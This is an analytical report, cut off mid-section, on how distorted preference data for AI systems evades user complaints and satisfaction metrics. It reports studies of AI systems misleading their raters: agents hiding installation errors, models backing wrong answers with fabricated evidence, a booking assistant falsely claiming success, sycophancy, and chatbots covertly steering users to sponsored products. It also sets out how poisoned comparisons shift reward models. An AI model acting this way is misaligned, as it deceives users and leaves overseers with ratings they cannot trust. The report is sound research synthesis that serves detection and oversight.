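# Why distorted preference data escapes user complaints and satisfaction metrics

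## Preference data, signal capture and the argument in outline

Preference data are the ratings, comparisons, clicks and choices from which an AI system infers what people want. Chatbots, video feeds and travel assistants all rely on such data because nobody can write down in advance a complete formula for a good answer or a good hotel. This reliance gives some outsiders a motive to interfere. An interested party, meaning a firm, state or group that gains if the system favours certain outputs regardless of what users want, can distort the data without changing what people want. Users would then get worse service, but there is a serious argument that they often neither complain nor report lower satisfaction. If it is right, a company can infer little from few complaints and steady scores about whether its data are sound.

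### How a system learns from preference data

The standard method for training language models on human preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it in three steps. A developer first trains a language model to follow instructions. People then judge the model's outputs, and the developer uses their judgments to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how a person would judge a new output. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that its outputs score higher with the reward model. The method is useful because people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one.

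In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied these steps to GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. They hired 40 contractors to rank alternative outputs for the same prompt and trained the reward model on about 33,000 prompts. The contractors preferred the resulting model's outputs to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that the procedure fitted the model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and researchers. The word "stated" matters because training has access only to what people report.

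A reward model usually turns comparisons into scores by means of the Bradley-Terry formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two options, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scored option's chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, and the data provide direct evidence only about options that somebody compared. Lambert similarly points out that the "chosen" answer in a comparison is only better than the alternatives shown, and that all the answers, including the chosen one, may be wrong.

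The formula also shows how biased comparisons distort the scores. Suppose that 70% of honest users prefer hotel A to hotel B, which puts A's fitted score about 0.85 above B's. An interested party then adds comparisons that all favour B. When these make up 20% of the total, A's recorded share falls to 56% and its lead to 0.24. When they make up 30%, A's share falls to 49% and B comes out ahead, although no honest user has changed their mind.

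Paid comparisons are expensive; Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000. User feedback is free to the provider. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) says it is also attractive because it fits the provider's commercial interest in satisfied, active users and lets a model adapt to each person. The simplest form of user feedback is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. ChatGPT also occasionally shows a user two responses to the same question, and the user picks the better one.

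Users know their own questions best, but nobody checks their labels. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) propose scoring each user's attentiveness from 0 (random choice) to 1 (careful, honest judgment) and discarding the labels of inattentive users. This reduces the noise from careless labels, but deliberate distortion is harder to catch this way. The score depends on how often a user picks the stronger of two models, so a person who judged honestly on every subject except hotels would probably pass.

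Engineers at Meta have trained a chatbot on an even lighter signal. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a reward model from "Love" reactions, the heart emojis that Meta AI users can attach to a message. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. In a live test, the version that weighted this signal most heavily drew 28% more Love reactions than the baseline. Too much weight on it also produced sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Han and colleagues use the same reward model to decide what to release. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its scores correlated at 0.95 with the live change in Love reactions, so a low score can block a launch. They recommend other checks alongside it and call user feedback "occasionally adversarial". Still, Love reactions supply both the training signal and part of the quality check, so a distortion in them would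 affect both.

Recommender systems, which choose videos or products for a feed, learn mostly from users' behaviour. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), on a deployed video recommender, claims that user feedback signals "directly reflect real user preferences". In live tests, training on these signals raised watch time by 0.610%, compared with 0.537% for training on a reward model. But watch time is also behaviour, so the gain does not show whether behaviour reflects preference.

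### Signal capture and preference change

Signal capture occurs when an interested party distorts preference data so that it no longer reflects what people want, even though their wants haven't changed. The party might buy ratings, run accounts that click on its products, or place its own people among the labellers. A captured system is an AI system whose developer trains or steers it on such data.

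Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) give a formal version in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Each labeller has a fixed reward function, which describes what that labeller values, but may report comparisons as if they had a different one. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under one existing training method, a single strategic labeller can in the worst case make the result almost arbitrarily bad. In their construction, one labeller disagrees strongly with all the others and overstates a preference about a feature that nobody, including this labeller, cares about. The exaggeration pulls the trained system away from what the others want.

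This is a worst-case result for rewards that are linear in known features, and it does not measure how often real labellers behave this way. The same paper also shows that, with k labellers, any method that makes honesty every labeller's best strategy achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best attainable average welfare. The paper's proposed method, which takes a median across labellers, comes close to both making honesty the best strategy and maximising average welfare, but only under further assumptions.

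Small distortions may also grow during training. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied skews that had entered preference data by accident. In a sample of training comparisons where only one of the two responses contained jargon, people had preferred the response with jargon 54.4% of the time. Yet on test pairs that differed mainly in jargon, reward models trained on the same dataset disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. The experiment did not test deliberately planted skews, but it gives reason to doubt that a slight skew in the data stays slight in the model.

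Preference change is a different problem, in which what people want itself changes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with Bob, whose recommender can show him conspiracy theories. At first Bob hates them, and the first exposure scores −100. That exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and every later one scores +100. Over three or more steps, a system that maximises Bob's total score, counting each reaction as it comes in, will always show him the theories. His clicks accurately reflect what he wants at each step, even though the first exposure changed what that is.

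A thought experiment separates signal capture from preference change. The user sees full descriptions of two options, the one the system favours and the one it would have offered on undistorted data. After signal capture the user picks the second, but after preference change they may well pick the first and truly prefer it. Real cases can involve both, since a traveller who keeps staying in one chain's hotels may grow fond of them.

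Older work on tampering covers both under one heading. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) separates the true feedback from the feedback that a learning system observes, and places a corruption function between the two. In its example of a personal assistant, the assistant's own actions cause the corruption, which may affect the user's preferences or the feedback directly. In signal capture, an outside party causes the corruption. Signal capture also differs from plain error. No interested party was involved when OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal in the GPT-4o update of April 2025 and the model became too flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the flattery partly to users' own leaning towards agreeable answers.

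The distinction between preference change and signal capture matters for explaining why users don't complain. People whose preferences have changed have no complaint if they now want what they get, but this explanation doesn't apply to signal capture.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a travel assistant handles 10 million bookings a year, one per user. A hotel chain has distorted the ratings data the assistant learns from, so the assistant sends one user in five to the chain's hotel when it would otherwise have sent them elsewhere. The hotel it would have offered them on undistorted data is the counterfactual option. The counterfactual loss is the value of that option to the user minus the value of what they received, which here is $10 for each affected user.

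One of these travellers might otherwise have booked a $150 hotel that was worth $190 to her. The chain's hotel has the same price but is worth $180 to her, so she comes out $30 ahead instead of $40.

| Quantity (invented) | Value |
|---|---|
| Bookings a year, one per user | 10 million |
| Users sent to the chain's hotel instead of a better option | 2 million |
| Counterfactual loss for each of them | $10 |
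| Total loss a year | $20 million |
| Average loss over all users | $2 |

The $20 million is what users lose. The chain's profit could be larger or smaller.

The setting is realistic, but the scale is not meant as an estimate. Google began rolling out hotel booking inside its AI Mode in the United States in August, according to Observer's *A.I. Is Rewriting Travel Discovery. Can Booking Platforms Keep Up?* (2026). Traffic from large language models still accounts for less than 1% of Booking Holdings' room nights, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can Plan the Trip but Booking Holdings Wants the Transaction*.

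### The puzzle and the premises

So two million people a year get a worse hotel than they otherwise would have, and what they want has not changed. Why would they not notice?

Many people in the industry seem to expect that they would. In remarks that appear in View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that taking payment to rank a worse hotel above a better one would be "probably catastrophic" for the user's relationship with ChatGPT. Altman was talking about paid ranking, which needs no distorted data, but the commercial logic would be the same, and it deters companies only if users find out.

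The argument that they often will not find out concerns what complaints and satisfaction metrics can detect. (A satisfaction metric is any aggregate measure of user approval, such as thumbs-up rates, survey scores or retention.) It does not claim that any given system is captured. It has four premises and a conclusion, numbered here as five steps:

1. A complaint about worse service needs a comparison with what one would otherwise have had.
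2. The system controls much of that comparison, because it selects the options that the user sees.
3. People judge their satisfaction against what they expected, and the system helped to set those expectations.
4. Each person's loss is too small to act on, even where the total is large.
5. Quiet users and steady scores are therefore weak evidence that the preference data are sound.

In step 5, an observation is "weak" evidence for sound data if it would be almost as likely with captured data. Complaints and scores can distinguish sound data from captured data only if capture would noticeably change them, and the first four steps give reasons why it might not.

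The traveller in the example has stayed in only one hotel. To complain that the recommendation left her $10 worse off, she would need to know about the other hotel, and the assistant determines whether she hears of it. Nicolas Maynard, the AI and data science chief of the hotel group Accor, said in The Straits Times' *Hotels strive to be found as AI models conduct travel search* that a Google search gives 50 results while ChatGPT gives five. If the assistant also accurately described the chain's hotel as a pleasant, ordinary place to stay, she has no disappointment to report. Even if she did suspect something, $10 would hardly justify an afternoon of checking.

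Williams and colleagues showed the role of visibility in a cruder setting by training a booking assistant on feedback from simulated users who could not see whether a booking had gone through. When the booking tool failed, admitting the error tended to earn bad ratings, so the trained model often claimed success instead, which earned good ones. A real traveller would discover that lie at the airport, but the traveller in the invented example will make no such discovery because her booking is genuine and her room is fine.

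The argument depends on the loss being small and hidden. If the chain's rooms were filthy or each guest lost $500, users could tell that something was wrong without knowing of any alternative, and the argument would give no reason to expect them to stay silent.

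## Options the user never sees

What signal capture costs a hotel guest depends on a second hotel, one that the assistant never mentioned and that she therefore cannot rate.

### The loss as a formula

Let x be the option a user received and c the counterfactual option. Let v be what an option is worth to the user after paying for it, on a scale where not booking counts as zero. Then

counterfactual loss = v(c) − v(x).

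Ordinary feedback depends only on x. For example, a guest might press thumbs-up when v(x) is above zero and complain when it is below −$50. Neither action depends on v(c), so the loss can be any size without changing what the guest does.

A guest might end up $10 better off by booking the chain's hotel than by not booking, when the hidden hotel would have left him $20 better off. He sincerely presses thumbs-up, but he has lost $10 compared with booking the hotel he never saw. The traveller in the earlier example lost the same amount, although she got more out of her stay. If the hidden hotel would have left him $200 better off, he would have lost $190 and still pressed thumbs-up.

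Capture can still lower average scores, because the affected guests get a slightly worse hotel than they otherwise would. To detect this in the invented example, a company would need ratings fine enough to register an average drop of $2. It would also need to compare them with scores from before the capture or from a holdout, a randomly chosen group of users on a different version of the system. If the distortion was in the data from the start, there are no earlier scores.

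### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists classify goods by when a buyer can judge them. In 1970 Phillip Nelson separated search qualities, which a buyer can check before paying, from experience qualities, which a buyer can judge only by using the product. Clothes are a standard example of a search good, and wine of an experience good. Nelson argued in *Advertising as Information* that an advertisement can give direct information about search qualities.

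*Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the idea of credence qualities, which are expensive to judge even after purchase. A car owner whose engine runs again after a repair seldom knows whether it needed the new part. Dulleck and colleagues explain in *The Economics of Credence Goods* that buyers of such goods can observe the benefit but not whether the quality was what they needed. Judging the quality is expensive but possible, since the car owner could pay a second mechanic to inspect the old part.

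The outputs of AI systems fall into all three classes:

| Class | When the user can judge | AI outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Before relying on it | A rewritten email, a picture made to order, the price of a room |
| Experience | After using it | A recipe, a film recommendation, the hotel room itself |
| Credence | Rarely, even afterwards | Medical or legal advice, a summary of a report the user will not read, the choice of one hotel over the others |

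After one night in a hotel, a guest knows whether the bed is comfortable, so the room is an experience good. The recommendation that led her there is a credence good, because even a longer stay won't show her whether a better hotel was available at the price. When she presses thumbs-up, she is mostly judging the room, but a developer who trains on her response uses it as a judgment of the recommendation.

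### Why more feedback of the same kind does not help

Machine-learning researchers use the term "bandit feedback" for data that record an outcome only for the option chosen. The name comes from "one-armed bandit," a slang term for a slot machine. A gambler who plays one machine in a row learns what it paid but not what the others would have paid.

Suppose all 2 million affected guests rate their stays, and their ratings have a standard deviation of one star. The standard error of the average rating is one star divided by the square root of 2 million, or about 0.0007 stars. The company now knows very precisely how much these guests liked the chain's hotel on average. But it has no ratings from them of the hotels they would otherwise have stayed in, and another 2 million ratings of the chain's hotel would not supply any.

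A system can use ratings from other people who stay in those hotels to estimate what the affected guests would have thought, but the chain has distorted the ratings data. In the earlier example with hotels A and B, enough false comparisons cut A's recorded share to 49%. With a thousand comparisons, the share would scatter around that figure, and with ten million it would be almost exactly 49%. A larger sample reduces random noise, but it doesn't reduce the error from false comparisons if their proportion stays the same.

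Randomly varying what users see can provide the missing data. If the assistant sent 1% of the affected guests to the hotels it would have chosen without the distorted data, 20,000 people would rate those hotels after staying there. The company would have to analyse those ratings separately from the distorted ones. It would also have to accept that some random choices turn out worse, and a company that trusts its data sees little reason to do so.

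### Alternatives that do not come to mind

People also overlook alternatives that nobody has hidden. Frederick, Novemsky and colleagues (2009), in *Opportunity Cost Neglect*, asked 150 students whether they would buy a DVD for $14.99. Some could decline by answering that they would not buy it, and others by answering that they would keep the $14.99 for other purchases, which amounts to the same thing. The share willing to buy was 75% with the first wording and 55% with the second.

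In a version with real money, 88 students chose between a $10 mug and a $3.99 mug. A note that the cheaper mug left them $6.01 to spend on something else raised the share choosing it from 40% to 60%, a borderline statistically significant difference. Careful thought did not remove the effect in another experiment, where some students listed the pros and cons of two stereos before choosing. A reminder of the $300 price difference swayed them about as much as it swayed the other students. Without the reminder, only 13% of those who made lists mentioned anything else the money could buy.

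Later evidence suggests the effect is much smaller. *Opportunity cost neglect* (Maguire, Persson and Tinghög, 2023) pooled 39 experiments and found an average effect of 0.22 standard deviations, compared with 0.45 to 0.85 in the 2009 work. Without the 2009 experiments, the average was 0.16. With an effect of 0.22, a reminder could still raise an option's share from 50% to about 60%.

This is modest support for the premise, and it comes from people who already knew that money has other uses. The hotel guest is at a greater disadvantage, because a general reminder about alternatives won't make her think of a hotel she has never heard of.

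### Raters who see only part of what happened

Missing information makes feedback less informative, and it can also push a system towards worse behaviour. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses RLHF when the rater sees only part of what the system did.

In their model, each run of the system has a true value to the rater. The rater sees only some observations of the run, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what happened. When comparing two logs, the rater tends to prefer the one with the higher expected value under that belief, with the same kind of randomness as in the Bradley-Terry formula. Standard RLHF treats each judgment as if the rater had seen everything. The reward model therefore learns apparent value, meaning how good a run looks to the rater, and training pushes the system to maximise it.

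In the main example, an agent has to install drivers for an Nvidia graphics card and then CUDA, a package for running calculations on the card. It can skip CUDA, install it normally, or install it with an extra instruction that discards any error messages. A successful installation appears in the log with or without that instruction. If the log has no message about CUDA, the rater cannot tell whether the agent skipped the step or tried, failed and hid the errors. Let p be the probability that the rater assigns to a hidden failure.

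In a hypothetical example, a successful installation is worth 10, skipping it 0, a failure with a visible error −5, and a hidden failure −8 because the user will waste time tracking it down. Half of all attempts succeed.

- Installing normally is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−5) = 2.5 on average.
- Hiding errors is really worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−8) = 1.
- Hiding errors appears to be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−8p) = 5 − 4p.

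The agent should install normally. But 5 − 4p is greater than 2.5 whenever p is below 0.625, so training will teach the agent to hide its errors unless the rater is quite suspicious of a silent log. Lang and colleagues derived a similar threshold for their own values, and in their simulations the agent's behaviour changed exactly where they had calculated it would.

They then define two kinds of error. Overestimation is the amount by which a run's apparent value exceeds its true value, and underestimation is the amount by which it falls short. Each counts as zero when the error goes the other way. Averages of these errors give two ways in which a trained system can compare badly with a reference system:

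- **Deceptive inflation:** the trained system causes more overestimation than the reference system and has a higher apparent value.
- **Overjustification:** the trained system causes less underestimation than the reference system but has a lower true value.

Hiding the errors is deceptive inflation. In the example of overjustification, an agent has to install NumPy, a Python library, with default settings that record only errors, so a successful installation leaves no message. If the rater suspects that a missing message means the agent skipped the job, training favours long, detailed logs, even though the rater would rather not read them.

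Theorem 4.5 connects these definitions to RLHF for cases where a given run always produces the same observations. Suppose that system O has the highest possible apparent value but not the highest true value, while system T has the highest true value but not the highest apparent value. Lang and colleagues prove that O must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to T. The proof rests on an identity that holds for the averages of any system:

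apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation.

O has a higher apparent value than T but a lower true value, so it must cause more overestimation or less underestimation than T does. Either one meets the corresponding definition.

The theorem concerns hidden parts of what a system did, whereas here the assistant failed to offer the guest a hotel. Similar reasoning applies if she is rating how well the assistant searched. Suppose she is 90% sure that it found the best hotel for her money, and thinks she lost $10 if it didn't. She then expects a loss of $1. If the assistant did miss the best hotel and she lost $10, she overrates the search by $9. Lang and colleagues mention recommender systems as a related case, since users' feedback there does not depend on information they never saw.

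Their rater is simplified to a single person with fixed values. They also note that the problem would disappear if the rater reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the system behaved, which they call unrealistic. A guest who knew how often the assistant favoured the chain could discount its suggestions accordingly, but she cannot learn that from her own booking.

A developer who knows what the rater saw and believed can repair some of the damage. Lang and colleagues simulated four cases in which standard RLHF missed the best behaviour. A version that modelled the rater's limited view found the best behaviour in three of the four, though they attribute one of those successes to luck.

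They also prove a limit on such repairs. Two different sets of values can give the same expected value to everything the rater might observe. The rater would then make the same choices under either set, so even unlimited feedback and a perfect model of the rater's beliefs could not show which set is right. In the CUDA example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent turned off error messages, so feedback can reveal only an average of the values of those two outcomes. The NumPy example has no such ambiguity, so a small mistake in modelling the rater's beliefs would cause only a small error in the values learned.

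*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes a simpler change for cases where the rater's limited view is the only problem. During training, the developer shows the reward model only what the rater saw, instead of the whole run. In the hotel case, the developer would no longer read the guest's thumbs-up as a judgment on hotels she never saw, but still wouldn't know what she would have thought of them.

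### Approval without correctness

Lang and colleagues tested their theory on simulated raters. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment with human raters, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used RLHF to train small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They recruited 35 people to judge the answers, with up to three minutes per answer, and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs, with up to ten minutes per program. Participants were paid more for correct judgments.

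After the models were trained, the evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their outputs, depending on the set-up, while correctness barely rose. Approval of wrong programs rose from 30% to 48%. The trained models backed wrong answers with more convincing evidence, some of it fabricated, and wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. The evaluators spent at least as much time on these outputs as on outputs from before training, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the resulting models' wrong outputs misled people far less often.

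The models were small by today's standards, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors. But the experiment shows that approval can rise without a matching gain in quality, even when nobody is trying to distort the data.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) studied the same problem in online shopping. A chatbot could see the features of three products, but the 200 participants could not, so they had to ask it whether, say, a television had 8K resolution. Half the participants used a chatbot trained to earn good ratings at the end of a conversation, and half used one trained to earn good ratings after the outcome of the purchase was known. For both chatbots, the training ratings came from a language model playing the customer.

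Right after making their decisions, participants rated the two chatbots almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. But one chatbot's users made much worse decisions. Liang and colleagues scored a purchase that missed the participant's requirement as −1 and no purchase as 0. For a suitable purchase, they divided the lowest price of any suitable product by the price paid. Users of the other chatbot averaged 0.43, while users of the one trained on end-of-conversation ratings averaged −0.16. Once buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, that chatbot's average rating fell to 2.65, while the other's stayed at about 3.7.

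So participants did notice a bad purchase once they had the facts, but those facts covered only the product they had bought. Someone who paid $1,000 for a suitable television when another suitable one cost $800 would score 0.8, and the later information would not reveal the missing 0.2. Participants who bought nothing were told nothing more, so anyone the chatbot had wrongly steered away from a good product did not find out. Ratings given afterwards can reveal that a television lacks the promised resolution, but they would not reveal the hotel guest's $10.

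### Rival systems, friends and search engines

The main objection is that users don't have to rely on one assistant. A traveller can ask a rival assistant or a friend the same question, or search the web, and any of these might turn up the hidden hotel. Rival companies also have a commercial reason to find what the first assistant left out.

Users can find the missing option by comparing the assistant's recommendation with a second source. This works best when that source is independent of the distorted data and the options differ in something users can check before buying. If the chain's hotel costs $20 more for a similar room, or is further from the beach, a few minutes with a search engine will probably reveal it. A search page also lists many more hotels than an assistant does, so it is more likely to include the hidden one.

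Suppose one affected guest in ten consults a second source before booking. Half of these sources mention the hidden hotel, and half of the guests who see it recognise that it is better. That makes 50,000 people a year who book the better hotel and lose nothing. These numbers are invented too, and one in ten may be too high. Older research on shopping found that people search very little except when buying the most expensive goods, and assistants appeal to people partly because they save them the search.

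The 50,000 users would still have little to complain about. Each would see only that the assistant missed one good hotel, which an honest assistant also does from time to time. Only someone who compared many searches would notice that the assistant favoured the same chain too often, and an ordinary traveller makes just a few bookings a year. Comparing options can therefore protect individual users from the loss without the company learning that its data are distorted.

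Checking a second source fails altogether when that source depends on the same distorted data. If a hotel chain put its own people among one company's labellers, a rival company's assistant trained with different labellers is unaffected. But if the chain bought fake reviews on a large travel site, every assistant that learns from that site may favour the chain. A friend who chose a hotel by reading those reviews is not an independent source either.

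Agreement between two assistants can be misleading when the same fake reviews affect both. Suppose the assistants name the same hotel 60% of the time when the ratings are sound. If fake reviews affect only one of them, they might agree 20% of the time, so agreement is fair evidence that the ratings are sound. If the same fake reviews affect both, they might agree 60% of the time or more. Agreement is then no evidence of sound ratings, though a traveller who got the same answer twice would feel reassured.

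Comparison also fails when the user can't tell which option is better. The traveller might find both $150 hotels, with similar photographs and the same star rating, and have no way to tell that one is worth $10 more to her, since she can't spend the same night in both. If two pieces of legal advice conflict, at least one is wrong, but a client without legal training may not know which.

One result from Wen and colleagues suggests that showing people answers side by side does not solve this. They trained one of their question-answering models using a reward model built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two different models and pick the better one. Evaluators approved 47% of the model's wrong answers before this training and 70% after it.

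## Experiments in which people were steered towards a product

Researchers can randomly give some people a chatbot that pushes certain products and others one that does not, a comparison that users cannot make for themselves. They can then measure whether the promotion changed people's choices, whether people noticed it, and whether it made them less satisfied. If this report's argument is right, choices can change a lot while few people notice and satisfaction stays about the same.

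None of these measurements gives the counterfactual loss, which most of the experiments described here did not try to estimate.

### A bookshop with sponsored titles

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports one of the most detailed of these tests. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles with an average price of $7.40. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. A random fifth of the titles on display counted as "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

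Each reader used one of five versions of the shop:

- a search page with two sponsored books at the top of every ten results;
- a neutral chatbot that showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first, and described them all in the same even tone;
- a persuasive chatbot with the same layout and an instruction to talk readers into the sponsored book;
- a labelled version of the persuasive chatbot, with a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" tag on each promoted book;
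- a covert version of the persuasive chatbot, with an instruction to hide what it was doing.

The chatbots ran on five models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the models in how often readers chose sponsored books.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection accuracy | Satisfaction (1–5) |
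|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 4.00 |
| Neutral chat | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 4.19 |
| Persuasive chat | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 4.16 |
| Labelled persuasive chat | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 4.11 |
| Covert persuasive chat | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 4.11 |

Putting sponsored books first made little difference, but persuasion made a large one. The persuasive chatbot raised the share choosing a sponsored book by 34 percentage points over the neutral chatbot, so it must have changed the choice of at least one reader in three. The covert version was less effective, but it still beat the neutral chatbot by 14 points. (The labelled and covert versions ran about two weeks after the others, so comparisons with them assume that similar people took part.)

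After choosing a book, readers said whether they had noticed any bias, and those who noticed bias then identified the books they thought the system favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of those books that were sponsored, and readers who noticed no bias scored zero. Only 22.3% of readers of the persuasive chat reported bias, but their accuracy was 80%. Among search users who reported bias, accuracy was 24%, which is close to guessing.

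A shop could have learned little about covert persuasion from a lack of complaints. With covert persuasion in the chat, 85% of readers reported no bias, compared with 89% in neutral chat, and the difference was not statistically significant. The readers were asked directly about bias, and presumably fewer would have reported it unprompted.

The fairest comparison of satisfaction is between the persuasive and neutral chatbots, which had the same layout. The persuasive chatbot scored 0.03 points lower on an average of four questions (95% confidence interval from 0.14 lower to 0.08 higher), and the overall experience was rated 4.16 in both groups. These results do not rule out a modest drop in satisfaction among the readers whose choices changed. If those readers were about a third of the group and accounted for the whole drop, a 0.14-point drop across the group would mean an average of about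 0.4 points among them.

Readers rated the overall experience 3.85 with search and between 4.03 and 4.16 with the four chatbots, all significantly higher than search. On the four-question satisfaction score, only the neutral and persuasive chatbots scored significantly higher than search. A shop that replaced its search page with the persuasive chatbot would have seen its scores rise while nearly three times as many customers chose sponsored books. People's approval of the chat format could have hidden any displeasure with the advice.

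Salvi and colleagues also found that praise for sponsored books was nearly universal but did not predict which conversations ended with the reader choosing one. The best predictors were caveats about the other books and perfunctory descriptions of them. Because the models chose their own tactics, these associations don't prove which tactics worked. Still, they suggest that a chatbot can steer readers away from books that are visible on the screen, as the four alternatives were, by giving readers little reason to want them.

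### What readers did once they knew

After the survey, each reader could keep the chosen book or take $1. The amount was low because almost everyone in a pilot had taken $2. Only 36% of readers kept the book, and the share did not differ significantly between versions. Salvi and colleagues then explained the purpose of the experiment, identified the sponsored books and offered the same choice again.

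About 152 of the 404 readers in persuasive chat kept the book the first time. After the debriefing, 26 of them switched to the dollar and 5 other readers switched to the book, so the share keeping the book fell from 37.6% to 32.4%. The share also fell by about 5 points in the labelled and covert versions, by 3.2 points in neutral chat, and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points in search. Most readers in every version preferred the dollar from the start, but 83% of those who had kept a book after persuasive chat still kept it once they knew about the promotion.

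The steering may have done readers no harm, since the five books on screen were the closest matches to the reader's request and some readers might have enjoyed any of them about equally. But keeping the book is poor evidence of this, because a reader keeps it if it is worth more than $1 to her, whatever the other books are worth. If the sponsored novel is worth $3 to her and another novel on the list is worth $5, she will keep the sponsored one both before and after the debriefing, although she has lost $2.

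Salvi and colleagues favour a different explanation, that the models produced "genuine conviction". This could mean that people's preferences changed, but a sales pitch can also change what people believe about a product without changing what they want. Someone who picks a novel because a chatbot called it gripping still wants a gripping novel, and will be disappointed if it is dull. The keep-or-cash choice cannot distinguish these cases, because nobody had read the book yet. Readers of the persuasive chat were no more confident that their book suited them than readers of the neutral chat (3.79 versus 3.84 out of 5), which is a little surprising if they had acquired a new taste.

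A simpler explanation for why they kept the book is that the debriefing offered them only a dollar in its place. The debriefing identified the sponsored books, but it could not show a reader which book she would have preferred, because the experiment did not measure that. Learning that one title was sponsored also would not give her a fair description of the other four, which the chatbot had talked down. This seems the safest reading, because it follows from the design. It leaves open whether readers had lost anything, because any loss would be relative to another book, and they were not offered one.

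The 5-point fall is also hard to interpret. Readers of the neutral chat had chosen sponsored books only slightly more often than chance, yet their keep rate fell by 3.2 points. So some of the fall in the persuasive versions probably reflects irritation at the manipulation rather than a fresh judgment of the book. Salvi and colleagues describe it as "psychological reactance", resistance to a perceived attempt at control.

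A better test would show readers neutral descriptions of all five books after the debriefing and let them exchange theirs for free. If the share holding a sponsored book then fell from 61% back towards the 27% found in neutral chat, that would be good evidence that the persuasion had steered many readers away from a book they preferred. If hardly anyone swapped, either the books were about equally good or the persuasion had lasted. Ratings after reading would then help show whether readers had a new taste or had only believed the pitch.

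### Knowing about the steering while choosing

The debriefing came after the choice, but even an earlier warning did not help much. In the labelled version, readers knew that the chatbot would promote some books and could see which ones, and 55.5% still chose a sponsored book. The 5.7-point difference from the unlabelled version was not statistically significant.

An early experiment with GPT-4 had already suggested that noticing the steering gives limited protection. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) asked 528 people in the United Kingdom to talk to a shopping assistant about two novels by Haruki Murakami. The assistant favoured *Norwegian Wood* with one group and *Kafka on the Shore* with the other. Werner and colleagues estimated from the difference between the groups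 that about 36% of participants would have switched books if the assistant had favoured the other one. The effect was somewhat weaker among people who noticed the steering, but it was still significant.

In that experiment 61% of participants noticed, a much higher rate than in the persuasive bookshop. They had several advantages that a hotel guest lacks. The instructions had told them that the assistant served a hypothetical seller who preferred to sell some books over others. They were comparing only two titles, and the assistant mentioned the favoured one about 1.7 times as often. They could also earn £2 for correctly answering whether it had tried to influence them and in which direction. The purchase was hypothetical, though, and Werner and colleagues report no measure of satisfaction, so their results cover only choice and detection.

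In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested a chatbot that inferred a user's interests from the conversation and worked a related product into its replies. Of the 179 participants, one group saw no advertising, another saw unlabelled advertising and a third saw advertising with a disclosure. Participants found the answers with unlabelled advertising more credible and helpful than the answers with no advertising.

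The higher ratings for the chatbot told to advertise are a clearer case of misplaced approval than anything in the bookshop experiment. In separate automated tests, the instruction to advertise slightly lowered the chatbot's performance, by about 2% on some benchmarks. Those tests did not use the participants' questions, so they do not prove that the answers people preferred were worse, but they provide no evidence that the higher ratings reflected higher quality.

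Even with the disclosure, 49.15% of participants noticed no advertising. Since the sample had three groups, this figure probably represents 29 out of 59 people, and the true share could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. More importantly, when people did learn about the advertising, they judged the practice manipulative and intrusive, and the chatbot less trustworthy.

Disclosure seems to change people's opinion of a system more than their attachment to a product they have already chosen. Most people in the bookshop experiment kept their book, while Tang and colleagues' participants turned against the chatbot. If so, people may approve of a service only because they don't know how it works, and their ratings before they find out are a poor guide to how they would rate it afterwards. The researchers in these experiments knew about the promotion and could reveal it, but a company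 affected by signal capture can't disclose the distortion in its data if it doesn't know about it, which may be the case.

### When the promoted product is worse

In the book experiments, nobody knew whether the promoted title was the worse choice for a given reader. Experiments with prices and fees can come closer to determining this.

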